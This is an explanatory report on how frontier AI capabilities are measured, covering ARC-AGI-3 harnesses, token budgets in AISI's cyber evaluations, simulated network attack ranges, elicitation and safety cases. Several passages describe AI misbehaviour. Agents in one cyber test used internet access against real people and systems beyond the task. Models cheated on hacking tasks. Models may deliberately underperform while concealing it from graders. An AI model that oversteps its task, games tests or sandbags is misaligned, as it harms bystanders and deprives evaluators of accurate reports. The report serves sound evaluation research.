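NVIDIA later reported 100% for Claude Opus 5 inside its agent system AVO, and presented this as a rise from a 30% baseline. However, ARC Prize measured the 30% on the secret set of games, whereas AVO played the public set. ARC Prize doesn't accept scores from the public games, and in its paper it calls testing on them "emphatically not a valid measure of progress towards AGI [artificial general intelligence]".

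The result is still informative about Opus 5. AVO received each grid as text, without rules or goals, and completed all 183 public levels in 6,624 actions (news.baeke.info, 2026). With a similar harness called VISTA, the same model completed them in 7,542. NVIDIA warns that this isn't a controlled comparison, since the systems differ in several ways. Strands Agents' *Our production SDK hit 99.95% on ARC-AGI-3* describes a third harness with which Opus 5 completed every level. Because the three harnesses were built separately, the model's success can't depend on one developer's lucky design.

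The AI company Tufa Labs won ARC Prize's ARC-AGI-3 competition with a score of 72.56% on games that the system's builders couldn't see. The system runs offline, without any of the leading commercial models. In the spring, ARC Prize had concluded from the Duke experiment that special software doesn't carry over to unseen games. The competition result suggests that this was too pessimistic, but some of the score may come from training, since contestants can also train their models on games of the same kind.

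### Whether the harness supplied the ability

In July, soon after Sol scored 7.8%, The Algorithmic Bridge's *OpenAI GPT-5.6* suggested that low scores on the games might be an artefact that would vanish once models had better memory or a better grasp of games with unknown rules. Results from the rest of the year support both halves of that guess. The gap between a model's low score and its high one could mean that the harness supplied an ability the model lacked, or that the strict rules hid an ability it had.

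The evidence suggests that the Provider Adapter revealed an ability the model already had. The adapter contains no information about the games and no advice on how to play them. Everything it returns to the model comes from the model's own earlier work or from the record of play. The people who set the human baseline also remembered their own thinking from one move to the next, so in this respect the adapter is closer than the Standard harness to the human test.

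ARC Prize believes that a future general intelligence should be able to solve the games under the Standard conditions, choosing for itself what to write down. Deciding what will matter later is a real skill, and Astra's score of 62.7% reflects how well it could do this in September. But the Standard score combines the ability to work out a game with the ability to keep good notes, so a low score doesn't show which one the model lacked.

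Schema is different because its designers contributed to the result by deciding that a model should turn each game into a program and test it. Sol didn't reliably use this method on its own, or it would have scored better without help. But Sol wrote the programs, and the designers didn't tell it the rules of any game.

ARC Prize also ran Astra in PRO-LONG, a harness with a protected space for running code. In a maze game with guards, Astra wrote a program to navigate the maze, then one to handle combat, then another to model the moving patrols. ARC Prize rightly regards such results as the combined performance of the model and its tools, so no fixed share of the score can be assigned to either.

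A risk assessor mainly needs to know what a model can do when combined with memory and tools, and how hard that combination is to assemble. How much of the score to credit to each part matters for comparing intelligence. Any paying customer could switch on retained reasoning and compaction, and Strands Agents published the code of its harness. None of this required access to a model's internals or further training.

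### Saturation and the earlier ARC tests

Researchers call a test saturated when a perfect score leaves it with nothing more to measure. ARC Prize said at the launch that saturating ARC-AGI-3 would not be "proof of achieving AGI", and repeated this when it published Astra's scores. It called the result meaningful progress, but noted that the games have a narrow format, fixed goals and rules that always work the same way, unlike most of the world. ARC Prize plans to launch ARC-AGI-4 in the first quarter of 2027, with tasks that require new ideas.

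ARC-AGI-1, the original set of static puzzles, went through the same process earlier. Models took four years to get from 0% to 5% on it. Then in December 2024 OpenAI's o3, which had trained on the public puzzles, scored 75.7% within the leaderboard's $10,000 limit and 87.5% with 172 times as much computing, according to Chollet (quoted in Willison, 2024). The test used 100 private tasks, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024), so o3 solved about twelve more puzzles with the additional computing. Ten entries from three companies on ARC Prize's results page now have the same ARC-AGI-1 score, 98.5%, so the test no longer distinguishes the leading models.

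## How a limit on computing hides what a model can do

A capability curve plots a model's score against the computing it could use. The two scores that OpenAI's o3 earned on ARC-AGI-1, with less and with more computing, are points on such a curve. In 2026 AISI argued that testers should publish the curve, because a single score depends heavily on the computing limit they choose.

According to AISI's July 2026 briefing *More compute, more capability*, a score that is still rising when the tokens run out is a lower bound on what the model can do. If the score has levelled off, more of the same computing would add little, and the score is a fair guide to the model's ability in that setup. A reader who sees only the final score can't tell which case applies. In his conference talk *Implications of Large-Scale Test-Time Compute*, Noam Brown of OpenAI also asked testers for curves showing how scores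 change with computing, and wanted companies' safety frameworks to account for people who spend heavily on it.

AISI's first evidence came from an experiment in March with the security company Irregular. According to AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, each organisation tested models on some of its private hacking tasks with much larger budgets than usual. AISI allowed 50 million tokens per attempt, and Irregular allowed 1,000 turns. Models released in November 2025 benefited from budgets 10 to 50 times larger than testers typically set, while older models gained less. The models solved about 8% of AISI's tasks only after the budget rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens, so a tester who stopped at 10 million would have recorded those tasks as failures.

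In AISI's results, each doubling of the token budget added roughly the same number of percentage points to the success rate. AISI gives the example of a model that succeeds 5% of the time with 2 million tokens and might reach 30% with 50 million, a gain of about 5.4 points per doubling. If the pattern held, reaching 60% would take a budget of about 2.4 billion tokens. The pattern might not hold that far, and AISI says its samples were too small to estimate the success rates precisely.

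### Gains outside cybersecurity

McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026), in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, tested whether the effect extends to other fields. The team, mostly AISI staff, ran six models from Anthropic and OpenAI on five benchmarks with the same simple harness, which condensed long histories and let a model submit up to 999 answers to each task. They then compared scores at the compute budgets testers usually allow with scores at much larger ones.

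| Benchmark | Subject | Usual budget (tokens) | Larger budget (tokens) | Average gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam | Expert questions from many fields | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 |
| FrontierMath | Advanced mathematics | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 |
| TerminalBench | Tasks on a computer's command line | Up to 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 |
| SWE-Bench Pro | Changes to real software | Up to 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 |
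| HealthBench | Medical advice | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 |

The gains varied widely between models, and the FrontierMath figure rests on only twelve problems.

In its July briefing, AISI reports a gain of about 25% on the two software benchmarks in the table. That gain is larger than the table's because it is measured from 1 million tokens to 10 million, whereas the table starts from the most generous budgets in common use. Most of the improvement on software therefore comes within the first several million tokens. Many testers already allow that many, but a test that stopped at 1 million would miss the improvement.

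Scores on HealthBench hardly improved, although the computing budget grew more than 600-fold. AISI's explanation is that extra computing helps most where an agent can check its own work. An agent writing code can run it and see whether it crashes, but a model giving medical advice in this test had no tools and no patient to examine. McFadyen and colleagues add that the harness may have been a poor fit for the task, or that the AI model grading the answers may have been unable to recognise better ones.

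The scoring was generous, because one correct answer among all those submitted counted as a success. In half the runs, the model also received feedback on whether each answer was right. On Humanity's Last Exam, resubmitting added 25.2 points with this feedback and 9.3 without it. When the team counted only the first or last answer in the runs without feedback, success rates fell on most benchmarks. Part of the gain is therefore available only to someone who can recognise a correct answer, as a hacker usually can.

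### One long attempt or many short ones

A limit of 50 million tokens allows one long attempt or 25 attempts of 2 million tokens each. In a long attempt, the model has time to explore, notice a mistake and recover. With short attempts, it starts afresh each time, so a bad early decision can spoil only one of them.

If each short attempt succeeds with probability *p*, independently of the others, the chance that at least one of *n* attempts succeeds is

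1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*.

In AISI's example, a model succeeds 5% of the time with 2 million tokens and 30% of the time with 50 million. If the model has a 5% chance on every task, 25 short attempts use the same 50 million tokens and give it a 72% chance of at least one success, compared with 30% for the single long attempt. But the 5% could also mean that the model always solves one task in twenty and never solves the rest. In that case, 25 short attempts still solve only 5% of tasks, while the long attempt solves 30%. To find out which is true, a tester has to run each task several times and check the results for each one separately.

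Real results fall between these extremes. McFadyen and colleagues compared one attempt that used the whole token budget with ten attempts that each used a tenth of it, and counted the ten as a success if any one succeeded. Splitting the budget raised the average score on Humanity's Last Exam from 41.7% to 60.6%. On FrontierMath it raised the average only from 62.5% to 65.3%, and only when the total budget was close to 10 million tokens. With smaller budgets, each of the ten attempts was too short to make useful progress. Three of the newer models did better on FrontierMath with one long attempt.

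The model's score on HealthBench, which tests medical answers, rose from 50.1% to 78.4% when it could try ten times and somebody kept the best answer. A patient reading all ten would have no easy way to pick the best one.

Longer attempts can also waste tokens. *When Agents Slow Down* (2026) tracked how AI agents improved on open-ended tasks, in which a better solution may always exist. The agents improved quickly at first, then slowed until the same number of tokens would have achieved more in fresh, independent attempts. Human contestants in past competitions, by contrast, improved at an increasing rate. A tester who only extends one attempt may therefore underestimate what an attacker could achieve by restarting.

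### Why the longest tasks fail first

A fixed budget doesn't affect all tasks equally. AISI compared how long tasks take skilled humans with the fewest tokens that any tested model needed to solve them, using 78 of its own cyber tasks and 211 software tasks from METR, a research non-profit. The relationship is a power law:

tokens needed = *c* · *h*^*b*

Here *h* is the human time, *c* is a constant and *b* is the exponent, which AISI puts at roughly 0.7 to 1.0. A task twice as long needs twice as many tokens if the exponent is 1.0, and about 1.6 times as many if it is 0.7.

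AISI illustrates the law by saying that a one-minute task costs thousands of tokens, an hour-long task millions and a week of work billions. These figures rise much faster than the exponent allows. Suppose an hour-long task needs 1 million tokens:

- A one-minute task needs between 17,000 tokens (exponent 1.0) and 57,000 (exponent 0.7).
- A 40-hour working week needs between 13 million tokens (exponent 0.7) and 40 million (exponent 1.0).

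The power law's exponent would have to be about 1.9 for the number of tokens to rise from a million for an hour to a billion for a working week. The Decoder, in *UK's AI Security Institute finds standard benchmarks systematically underestimate...*, repeated AISI's round numbers next to the power law without pointing out that they don't match.

Evidence from individual long tasks is mixed. AISI estimates that its simulated company attack, The Last Ones, would take a human expert about 20 hours, and no model in the briefing finished it with fewer than 30 million tokens. That fits the exponent reasonably well. But on MirrorCode, a test of rebuilding existing programs from scratch, a model used up to a billion tokens on work that would take a human engineer weeks. A test of week-long tasks probably needs a limit of at least tens of millions of tokens, and perhaps far more.

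Longer tasks need more tokens, and this matters more than the exponent. If an hour-long task needs 1 million tokens, a model limited to 2.5 million will run out on tasks longer than about 2.5 to 3.7 hours, depending on the exponent. It will fail those tasks even if it has the skill to finish them.

This is only a rough guide, because some tasks need far fewer tokens than the law predicts. In May, AISI reported that GPT-5.5 always solved five of its six longest tasks, each of which takes a human at least eight hours, within 2.5 million tokens. The model solved the sixth every time once AISI removed the limit, so the limit had caused its failures on that task. AISI warns that the variation is large, that human time is an imperfect measure of difficulty, and that the number of tokens needed may fall as models improve.

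### The effect on estimates of progress

AISI measures progress in cyber skills by the time horizon at which models succeed 80% of the time. In the July briefing, AISI estimates that raising the token budget from 2.5 million to 50 million lengthens the horizon of the best models from about 2 hours to 14. For one recent model, the horizon grew from about 40 minutes to 4 hours.

The number of tokens therefore explains a lot, but not everything. A budget 20 times larger lengthened the horizon about sevenfold, whereas the power law predicts at least twentyfold if tokens were the only obstacle. Presumably models also make mistakes on long tasks, and more tokens don't fix them.

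The 14-hour figure is also less certain than the direction of the change. In May, the longest task in AISI's collection took 12 hours, so unless AISI has since added longer tasks, 14 hours is an extrapolation. AISI wrote in May that without the 2.5-million-token limit, models succeeded so often that it couldn't calculate time horizons. By July it was using a statistical method that gives an estimate even when models solve nearly every task, but the method can't replace missing data on harder tasks.

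The token budget also affects how fast models appear to improve. For models released over the previous year, AISI found that the trend in time horizons is about 60% steeper at 50 million tokens than at 2.5 million. The Decoder read the doubling times as 40 to 50 days at the larger budget and 67 to 91 days at the smaller one. AISI's better-known estimate, a doubling every 4.7 months, covers a longer period that began in late 2024. Applying the 60% increase to that estimate would give a doubling time of about three months, roughly twice that of the newer models at the larger budget.

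The trend is steeper because newer models gain more from extra computing. McFadyen and colleagues found that newer models solved harder tasks and, on most benchmarks, solved them more consistently. Token use fell less regularly. A small budget hides much of this improvement because the hardest tasks often need a long attempt.

*Two Kinds of Test-Time Scaling* (Tillman, 2026) suggests a reason for the change. Early reasoning models such as o1 seem to have improved with more computing only up to the amount they had used per task in training. If a developer trained such a model with at most 100,000 tokens of reasoning, giving it a million would not have helped. Over the past year, some models have begun to improve well beyond their training budgets, at least in some fields. Tillman argues that this makes dangerous abilities much harder to test for, because a developer can no longer assume that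 a model's performance will level off near the amount of computing it used per task in training.

AISI found that newer models did worse than their predecessors on roughly 10% to 30% of tasks, depending on the collection.

### Why AISI limits its own test

AISI's 2.5-million-token limit makes models comparable over time. It also lets AISI rank the best models, which would otherwise solve nearly everything in the collection. METR (2026) also gives this as a reason to fix a budget, but notes that a fixed-budget score becomes less useful when models keep improving at high spending.

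The limit on computing handicaps models in a hacking test much as ARC Prize's Standard harness does in a test of general intelligence. Someone who took the two-hour horizon from the capped test as the most an attacker could achieve would underestimate it by a factor of seven, according to AISI's estimate.

McFadyen and colleagues recommend comparing models at matched computing budgets across a wide range, rather than at one small budget, so that each new model adds a curve of scores to the record. This takes more computing, and it can't help when the tasks are too easy, because only harder tasks would separate models that already score close to 100%.

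AISI's way of drawing its curves may also exaggerate the effect of a limit. McFadyen and colleagues take each point on the curve from a long attempt, checking how many tokens the model had used when it first succeeded. METR points out that this matches a real short attempt only if the model would behave the same way in both. A model told it had only 2.5 million tokens might skip some checks and finish in time. METR says it is unclear how large this effect is.

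### What the computing costs an attacker

Attackers also have limited budgets. If a model could break into a company only with a million dollars of computing, few criminals would use it, so its score at a low budget would be a better guide to most of the danger than its score with unlimited computing.

However, the cost is small at the budgets in AISI's experiments. AISI reported in March that an attempt with the 50-million-token limit cost about $10 on average and always less than $60. Irregular's attempts cost from under $1 to almost $100. Even the 2.4 billion tokens in the earlier extrapolation would cost roughly $3,000 at the price of AISI's most expensive attempts.

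In December, AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reported that both models had broken through its hardest simulated network in every completed run. The earlier GPT-5.6 Sol had failed every time. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) estimates that the computing for GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run cost $50. The model had its cyber safeguards switched off, faced no security team and got a head start from a setup error, so a real attack would probably cost more. But a criminal group could afford even a hundred times as much, or $5,000.

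Irregular proposes measuring the cost per success, which is the cost of all attempts divided by the number that succeed. If attempts cost $10 each and three in ten work, a success costs about $33. This figure is high when budgets are very small, because almost every attempt fails, and rises again when they are very large, because the model uses tokens on attempts that have already gone wrong. The lowest cost per success between these extremes is a reasonable estimate of what a sensible attacker would pay, and it lets testers account for cost without choosing an arbitrary limit.

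Redwood Research's *Distinguish between inference scaling and "larger tasks use more compute"* distinguishes two reasons why models now use more computing. They take on larger tasks, which would also cost more to give to a person, and they may spend more relative to what a person would charge for the same task. Only the second makes AI less attractive compared with hiring someone. An attacker who would otherwise need 20 hours of an expert's time could spend a lot on tokens and still save money. Token prices are also falling, so an attack that is too expensive this year may be cheap later.

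High computing budgets are a bigger problem for testers than for attackers, because an attacker can stop after one success, whereas a tester needs many tasks and several attempts at each to estimate a success rate. Hugging Face's *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* describes a public leaderboard that spent about $40,000 on 21,730 runs. That is under $2 per run, far less than AISI's average at 50 million tokens.

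### Minimum informative budgets

Testers can't raise the budget forever, so they need a reasonable stopping point. AISI is working on what it calls a minimum informative budget, which testers find by checking when additional computing stops helping a model solve harder tasks. A failure above that budget is better evidence that the model lacks the ability, at least with that harness, than a failure below it, which may only mean that the model ran out of tokens.

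AISI hasn't settled on a precise definition, but McFadyen and colleagues use a simple test of whether a curve has flattened. They compare the score at the limit with the score at half the limit:

growth = (score at limit − score at half the limit) / log₁₀ 2

The result is the number of percentage points that a tenfold increase in tokens would add at the current rate. They count anything below 1 as nearly flat. If a model scores 60% with 5 million tokens and 61% with 10 million, the result is 3.3 and the tester should continue. If it reaches only 60.2%, the result is 0.7 and the curve is nearly flat.

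By this test, 50 million tokens wasn't enough for AISI's collection of short cyber tasks, because all ten models were still improving. On The Last Ones, three of five models were still improving at 100 million. The other two had levelled off. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had got stuck early in the attack, while Mythos Preview usually completed most of it. An earlier version of Mythos Preview was still improving at 100 million tokens when AISI tested it in April.

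A flat curve can mislead because the harness may have caused it. A model that forgets its early discoveries may get nothing from another 10 million tokens, then improve sharply once the harness helps it remember. A time limit can have a similar effect. McFadyen and colleagues therefore treat a flat curve as a property of their setup and don't rule out gains with other tools. Testers who knew the minimum informative budget would know that more tokens alone won't help, but they would still lack the upper bound that a developer needs before calling a model harmless.

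Finding this budget means paying for tests that exceed it. AISI hopes to forecast the results of expensive runs from cheaper ones, but hasn't yet shown that this works. It has released a tool that saves money by ending repeated trials once the estimated score is precise enough. AISI's *Optimal stopping* reports that the tool saved between 57% and 97% of the planned runs in tests on public benchmarks. The tool requires more data when a model succeeds less than 1% of the time, since one rare success may be the most important result in a test for danger. But it reduces only the number of attempts, so a task that needs 100 million tokens still needs that many on every attempt.

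Publishing the limit would take almost no effort, but most testers don't do it. McFadyen and colleagues checked 61 published sources of benchmark scores, including papers, company reports and leaderboards, and found that 42 gave no token budget.

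## How a threat-focused evaluation is built

The token budget is one of many choices testers make in measuring danger. They also have to decide which attackers concern them, choose tasks that can stand in for the attacks, and argue from the test results to real-world risk. *Safety case template for frontier AI* (Goemans, Buhl and colleagues, 2024) sets out these steps for hacking. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the risk from a system is acceptable. Engineers already write them for nuclear plants, railways and aircraft. The template covers an inability argument, in which a developer claims that a model couldn't do serious harm even without safeguards.

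The developer starts with a broad claim, such as "there is no unacceptable cyber risk", and breaks it into narrower claims until test results can support them. The narrowest claim might be "the model scored no higher than a cybersecurity apprentice on this set of tasks". Each link between claims relies on an assumption, and the template has a place for "defeaters", which are reasons a link might fail.

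### Writing the threat model

In the template, a threat model names an actor, a way of causing harm and a target. For example, someone with technical skills but no hacking expertise might use an AI model to find and exploit software flaws in critical national infrastructure. The tester then tests whether the model lets this person work as effectively as an apprentice, the next tier up.

There are too many such combinations to test, so Goemans and colleagues suggest starting with the easiest ones, which need the least sophisticated abilities. If a model can't help with these, it probably can't help with anything harder. This saves a lot of work, but it assumes that models and people find the same things hard. AISI warned in May 2026 that this isn't always true, because models can fail at tasks a person finishes quickly and succeed at others that people find hard. A model could therefore fail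 the easy scenario and still help with a harder one.

For attacks that don't yet exist, the template relies on monitoring after release and a written commitment to revise the safety case if new ones appear. That works less well for a model anyone can download, because the developer can't withdraw the copies.

### Choosing a stand-in task

Testers can't try a model on a real power station, so they use something similar. They then have to show that the substitute is representative, either by asking experts or by measuring how people with known skills perform on it.

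The usual substitute in cybersecurity is a capture-the-flag task, in which the player breaks into a prepared system to retrieve a hidden piece of text. Scoring is automatic. In his talk *Cyber Range Design at UK AISI*, Ghanem (2025) explained that AISI moved from adapting public tasks of this kind to building its own ranges because the public tasks were unrealistic, were too simple, and represented defensive monitoring poorly. They can also overstate ability. *Every Model Cheats* (Kouremetis, 2026) found that 37.1% of the passes on one set of hacking tasks involved cheating.

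Even hard capture-the-flag tasks test one skill at a time. Anthropic's Mythos Preview solved 73% of AISI's expert-level tasks in April 2026, according to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*. But a real attack can require dozens of steps across several machines, and a model that performs each step well may still lose track of the overall attack. AISI built its cyber ranges to test whether a model can carry out such a long sequence of steps.

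### AISI's two cyber ranges

The larger range, The Last Ones, simulates a company network of about 20 machines in four sections. The full attack takes 32 steps, from first surveying the network to controlling all of it. The other range, Cooling Tower, simulates an industrial control system, the kind of software that runs machinery, and its attack takes seven steps. Experts planted the weaknesses in both ranges, so each has a known solution.

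AISI's *Measuring AI Agents' Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* compares seven models released between August 2024 and February 2026. With 10 million tokens, the average on the company network rose from 1.7 steps for OpenAI's GPT-4o to 9.8 for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. Raising the budget tenfold, to 100 million tokens, improved results by up to 59%, and the operator needed no particular skill to get this gain. AISI's later tests extend the record:

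| Model tested on The Last Ones | Token limit | Average steps (of 32) | Complete attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 10 million | 1.7 | None |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 10 million | 9.8 | None |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 100 million | 16 | None |
| Mythos Preview, April 2026 | 100 million | 22 | 3 of 10 |
| Mythos Preview, newer version, May 2026 | Up to 100 million | — | 6 of 10 |
| GPT-5.5, May 2026 | Up to 100 million | — | 3 of 10 |

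Opus 4.6 gained about six steps from the tenfold increase. At that rate, it would have needed roughly 38 billion tokens to finish. Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced about two months after Opus 4.6 came out, finished within 100 million tokens. A tester who extrapolated from one model's curve would have badly misjudged how soon a complete attack would become affordable.

The steps vary in length. The best run in the seven-model study completed 22 of the 32 steps, or 69%, but AISI estimated that those steps would take a human expert only about 6 of the 14 hours needed for all 32, or 43%. The completed steps would take an expert about 16 minutes each on average, and the remaining ten about 48. The average number of steps completed therefore made models look closer to finishing than they were. The 14-hour estimate is uncertain, because AISI's posts from April onwards put the same range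 at about 20 hours.

The number of runs is small, and three successes in ten attempts are compatible with a true success rate anywhere from about 7% to 65% (95% confidence interval). The difference between three completions for the April version of Mythos Preview and six for the newer one could be chance, although AISI regards the newer version as stronger, and it was also the first model to complete Cooling Tower. The same caution applies to GPT-5.5's three completions of the company attack in ten attempts, which Axios had earlier reported as two.

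Cooling Tower also shows how a stand-in can measure the wrong thing. In the seven-model study, the most recent models averaged between 1.2 and 1.4 of its seven steps, and none got past three. Mythos Preview failed to complete it in April. AISI explained that the model had got stuck in the ordinary office-computing part of the range, so the test revealed little about its ability to attack industrial systems. By May, the newer version had completed the range in three of ten attempts.

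It can be hard to tell why a model gets stuck. In AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, the Chinese model GLM-5.2 kept pace with Opus 4.6 up to step 11 of the company attack and then stalled. AISI couldn't tell from the step counts whether GLM-5.2 lacked the hacking skill for the next step or the ability to keep a long plan going. The answer affects the threat model because a human partner could do the planning.

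### Giving the model what an attacker would have

Once testers have a task, they give the model whatever the assumed attacker would have. In its cyber tests, AISI let models use the internet and disabled the filters that developers use to block hacking requests, so that it could measure the most the models could do. It described these choices as common practice.

When a model with safeguards fails a test, its score doesn't show whether it lacked the ability or refused. A developer needs to know which, because an attacker might get around a refusal, which is easier than making up for a lack of ability. Anthropic therefore tests some models in a "helpful-only" version, which doesn't refuse harmful requests, as well as in the finished version. In its July 2026 tests of whether Claude Opus 5 could run a covert political influence campaign, the finished version refused, and the helpful-only version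 remained well below the ability needed to run one by itself.

Safeguards can also differ between products built on one model. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 describes them as two configurations of the same model. Fable, the version for general use, has additional safeguards that block certain biology and cybersecurity tasks. A test with those safeguards removed measures an ability that both products share but overstates what an ordinary Fable user can get.

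Realistic equipment can also make a test dangerous. AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) reports that agents in a cyber test used their internet access against real people and systems, beyond what the task called for. AISI paused its highest-risk tests, tightened control of internet access, began monitoring tests as they ran and reconsidered their design. By 1 October it could resume most of its work. These precautions are sensible, but if a model has less internet access in a test than a real attacker would give it, its score may understate what it could do for that attacker.

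### Drawing out the best performance

A model with the right tools can still fail for trivial reasons. METR's 2024 elicitation guidelines address this by distinguishing spurious bottlenecks from real ones.

A spurious bottleneck is a failure that is easy to fix and has little to do with the model's underlying ability. For example, the harness might cut off the end of the instructions, or the model might refuse on ethical grounds or submit an answer without checking it, despite having plenty of tokens left. A real bottleneck has no obvious fix, such as when the model misunderstands a difficult technical concept or fails to use information it read much earlier.

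METR recognised that some failures fall between the two, and called them trade-offs. For example, a model might check every step so carefully that it runs out of tokens. Telling it to check less would help on this task but cause mistakes on others.

The guidelines divide the tasks into a practice set and a test set. On the practice set, testers improve the harness, instructions and training until they have dealt with every spurious failure and the most important other failures. They then run the test set. If a spurious failure appears there, they can repair it and run the task again, or count the run as a success. They don't repair real failures at this stage.

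The rule excuses trivial bugs because an attacker would fix them, so counting them against the model would understate the danger. It doesn't let testers correct the model's reasoning on each test task, because they would then be measuring their own skill. ARC Prize had the same worry about harnesses, though METR allows far more help before the final test.

The distinction between spurious and real failures is only useful if testers can apply it consistently. METR says that an attentive person without specialist knowledge should be able to spot a spurious failure, and that a fix for it should work on nearly every kind of task. Testers also write a report on why each imperfect run fell short, and state that they know of no easy way to improve the results dramatically. METR suggested having another team try later, to check that claim. It hadn't yet run a full evaluation this way, and called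 its recommendations informed guesses.

Weak elicitation can distort a ranking of models. *Booz Allen ranked 18 AI models on hacking* (Constantin, 2026) reports that only Claude Mythos initially finished breaking into the consultancy's test network, but that a cheap harness then closed the gap between the models. The original ranking had therefore partly measured how well each model performed without that software, which is of little use to a company whose attackers can add it.

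Developers' reports from 2026 show some of METR's checks in use. In *Claude Opus 4.6*, the blogger thezvi quotes Anthropic's February account of checking its dangerous-capability tests for refusals and deliberate underperformance. Anthropic took a random sample of 1,000 transcripts from two partly trained versions of the model, the final version, and a helpful-only version. Claude Sonnet 4.5 then graded each transcript for signs of refusal, deliberate inaccuracy, or low helpfulness.

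Having a grader check transcripts is a practical way to find ordinary refusals. It works less well against a model that hides its ability on purpose, because the grader relies on signs in the transcript. Anthropic thought it unlikely that a model would deliberately underperform without mentioning it in its visible reasoning. thezvi doubts that developers can count on models continuing to mention it, and expects them to stop just when it matters most.

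Elicitation also takes time, and testers don't always do much of it. AISI says it made no special effort to improve the open models in its July comparison, so its results probably slightly understate what those models can do.

### Comparing the result with a threshold

Testers need to decide in advance what result would be worrying. In the template by Goemans and colleagues, a model crosses the threshold if it lets an actor do the stand-in task as well as someone from a higher tier. Setting that threshold requires good measurements of how people at each tier perform. If the apprentices in the comparison were unusually strong, the threshold would be too high, and a dangerous model could stay below it.

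A developer also has to decide what to do when the evidence is unclear. Anthropic's *System card* (2025) for Claude Opus 4 reports that the company couldn't rule out that the model would give meaningful help with biological weapons, at the level that requires its stricter ASL-3 safeguards. Anthropic had not shown that the model was dangerous, but it released the model with those safeguards because its rule required them unless it could show that the model was safe without them.

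The model may also pass the threshold so easily that the test can't measure how far past it the model is. Anthropic has since put less weight on simple yes-or-no thresholds. *Section 2*, an online summary of its system card for Mythos Preview, explains that the company's February 2026 policy relies more on an overall assessment of risk, with regular reports covering all its models. This lets Anthropic consider more evidence but makes it harder for outsiders to check whether a result should have changed a decision.

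### Arguing from a simulation to a real network

The last step is to argue that the result applies outside the test. AISI's original ranges had no active defenders and didn't penalize a model for actions that would set off an alarm, so AISI couldn't say whether Mythos Preview would succeed against a well-defended network.

RAND's *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* recommends adding active defenders for the same reason, and because models are beginning to solve ranges that lack them. AISI took a step in this direction with Zero Energy, the hardened range that GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra both solved. AISI spent five months building and securing the range with the security firm SpecterOps, and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre helped review the design.

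Unlike the earlier ranges, Zero Energy had no planted weakness. This makes a success more impressive, because the model has to find a weakness the designers didn't know they had left, but it also makes a failure harder to interpret, because the network might have no weakness at all. GPT-6.2 Astra removed that doubt by solving all 12 of its runs, which made the consistent failures of the older GPT-5.6 Sol better evidence of a real difference between the models.

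But the range was easier than many real networks in some respects, even apart from the setup error and the missing security team. *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026) lists other limits that AISI acknowledged. Automated protection ran on the machines, but AISI had turned off one group of Windows protections because it worked badly in the simulation. The network was also small and had no cloud services or real users, which makes it unlike most companies' networks.

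Other limits could have made the models look weaker than they are. Zorz reports that AISI thinks a better harness, a larger budget or a human steering the model could improve the results. AISI didn't measure how much the models could help a human attacker, so the test covers a threat model where the AI works alone.

According to Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra 'blew through' the UK's hardest cyber test in five hours*, AISI thinks the results support OpenAI's decision to rate both models "Critical", a threshold in OpenAI's own scheme for cyber ability. This is a reasonable use of the test because the rating concerns what the models can do. Estimating how many companies they could break into would require tests against defenders who respond and on a much wider variety of networks.

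### Three designs in biology

The same problem is harder in biology, because testers can't safely let anyone attempt the harmful task itself. They use several designs, each strengthening a different part of the argument.

The simplest threat-focused evaluation is a question test, in which the model answers questions about biology or laboratory problems and testers compare its answers with those of experts. Such tests are easy to repeat on every new model. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* describes models outperforming experts with PhDs on tests of this kind. But people can know a laboratory procedure and still fail to carry it out because their hands are unsteady or they don't notice that something has gone wrong.

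In an uplift study, testers recruit people with little experience and have them attempt safe laboratory tasks that need similar skills. They assign some participants at random to use an AI model and the others to work without it. The uplift is the difference in success:

uplift = success rate with AI − success rate without AI

A trial that compares novices working with and without AI measures how much the AI helps them, which depends partly on their ability to ask useful questions and recognise bad advice. Its weakness is that it needs many participants. Suppose 10% of novices succeed without AI and 20% succeed with it. To have an 80% chance of detecting this difference at the usual level of statistical significance, testers would need about 200 people in each group. A smaller study could easily miss it. Developers may also release stronger models before the trial finishes.

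The third design is a worst-case test. Testers train a copy of the model to do well in the dangerous field, then measure what that copy can do. This gives a better idea of the ability someone could reach than testing the model as released. It matters most for a model whose weights are public or might be stolen, because an attacker could also train it further.

But a worst-case test still needs a stand-in task. If the specially trained model only answers questions, testers have improved the elicitation without learning whether the answers would help anyone in a laboratory. An uplift study gives better evidence of that, but it usually uses an ordinary version of the model. To cover both weaknesses, testers would have to give novices the specially trained version, which would be expensive and require strict security.

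Developers combine methods. To evaluate Claude Opus 4, Anthropic used knowledge questions, uplift trials and tests in which experts tried to get dangerous help from the model. Similar results from several methods are more convincing than any one result, provided the methods don't share a flaw.

### Severity, likelihood and the pass rate

*How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (Yu, Engelmann and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 210 safety benchmarks and found that 166 of them, or 79%, relied mainly or entirely on the share of responses that pass or fail. Only 36 distinguished between more and less severe harms, and only 14 of those gave a principled justification for their severity scale.

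A pass rate gives neither the severity nor the likelihood of harm, because the questions in a test don't occur in the same proportions in real life, and one failure can be much more harmful than another. Yu and colleagues suggest a first correction:

calibrated frequency = (1 − refusal rate) × how common such requests are

Claude 3 Haiku, an older Anthropic model, refused 97.8% of self-harm prompts and 95.1% of hateful prompts in a benchmark. In a large collection of real conversations, about 0.05% of requests concerned self-harm and 0.14% concerned hate. Multiplying each topic's share of requests by the fraction the model failed to refuse gives roughly 1 answered self-harm request and 7 answered hateful requests per 100,000 requests overall, although the two refusal rates are almost the same.

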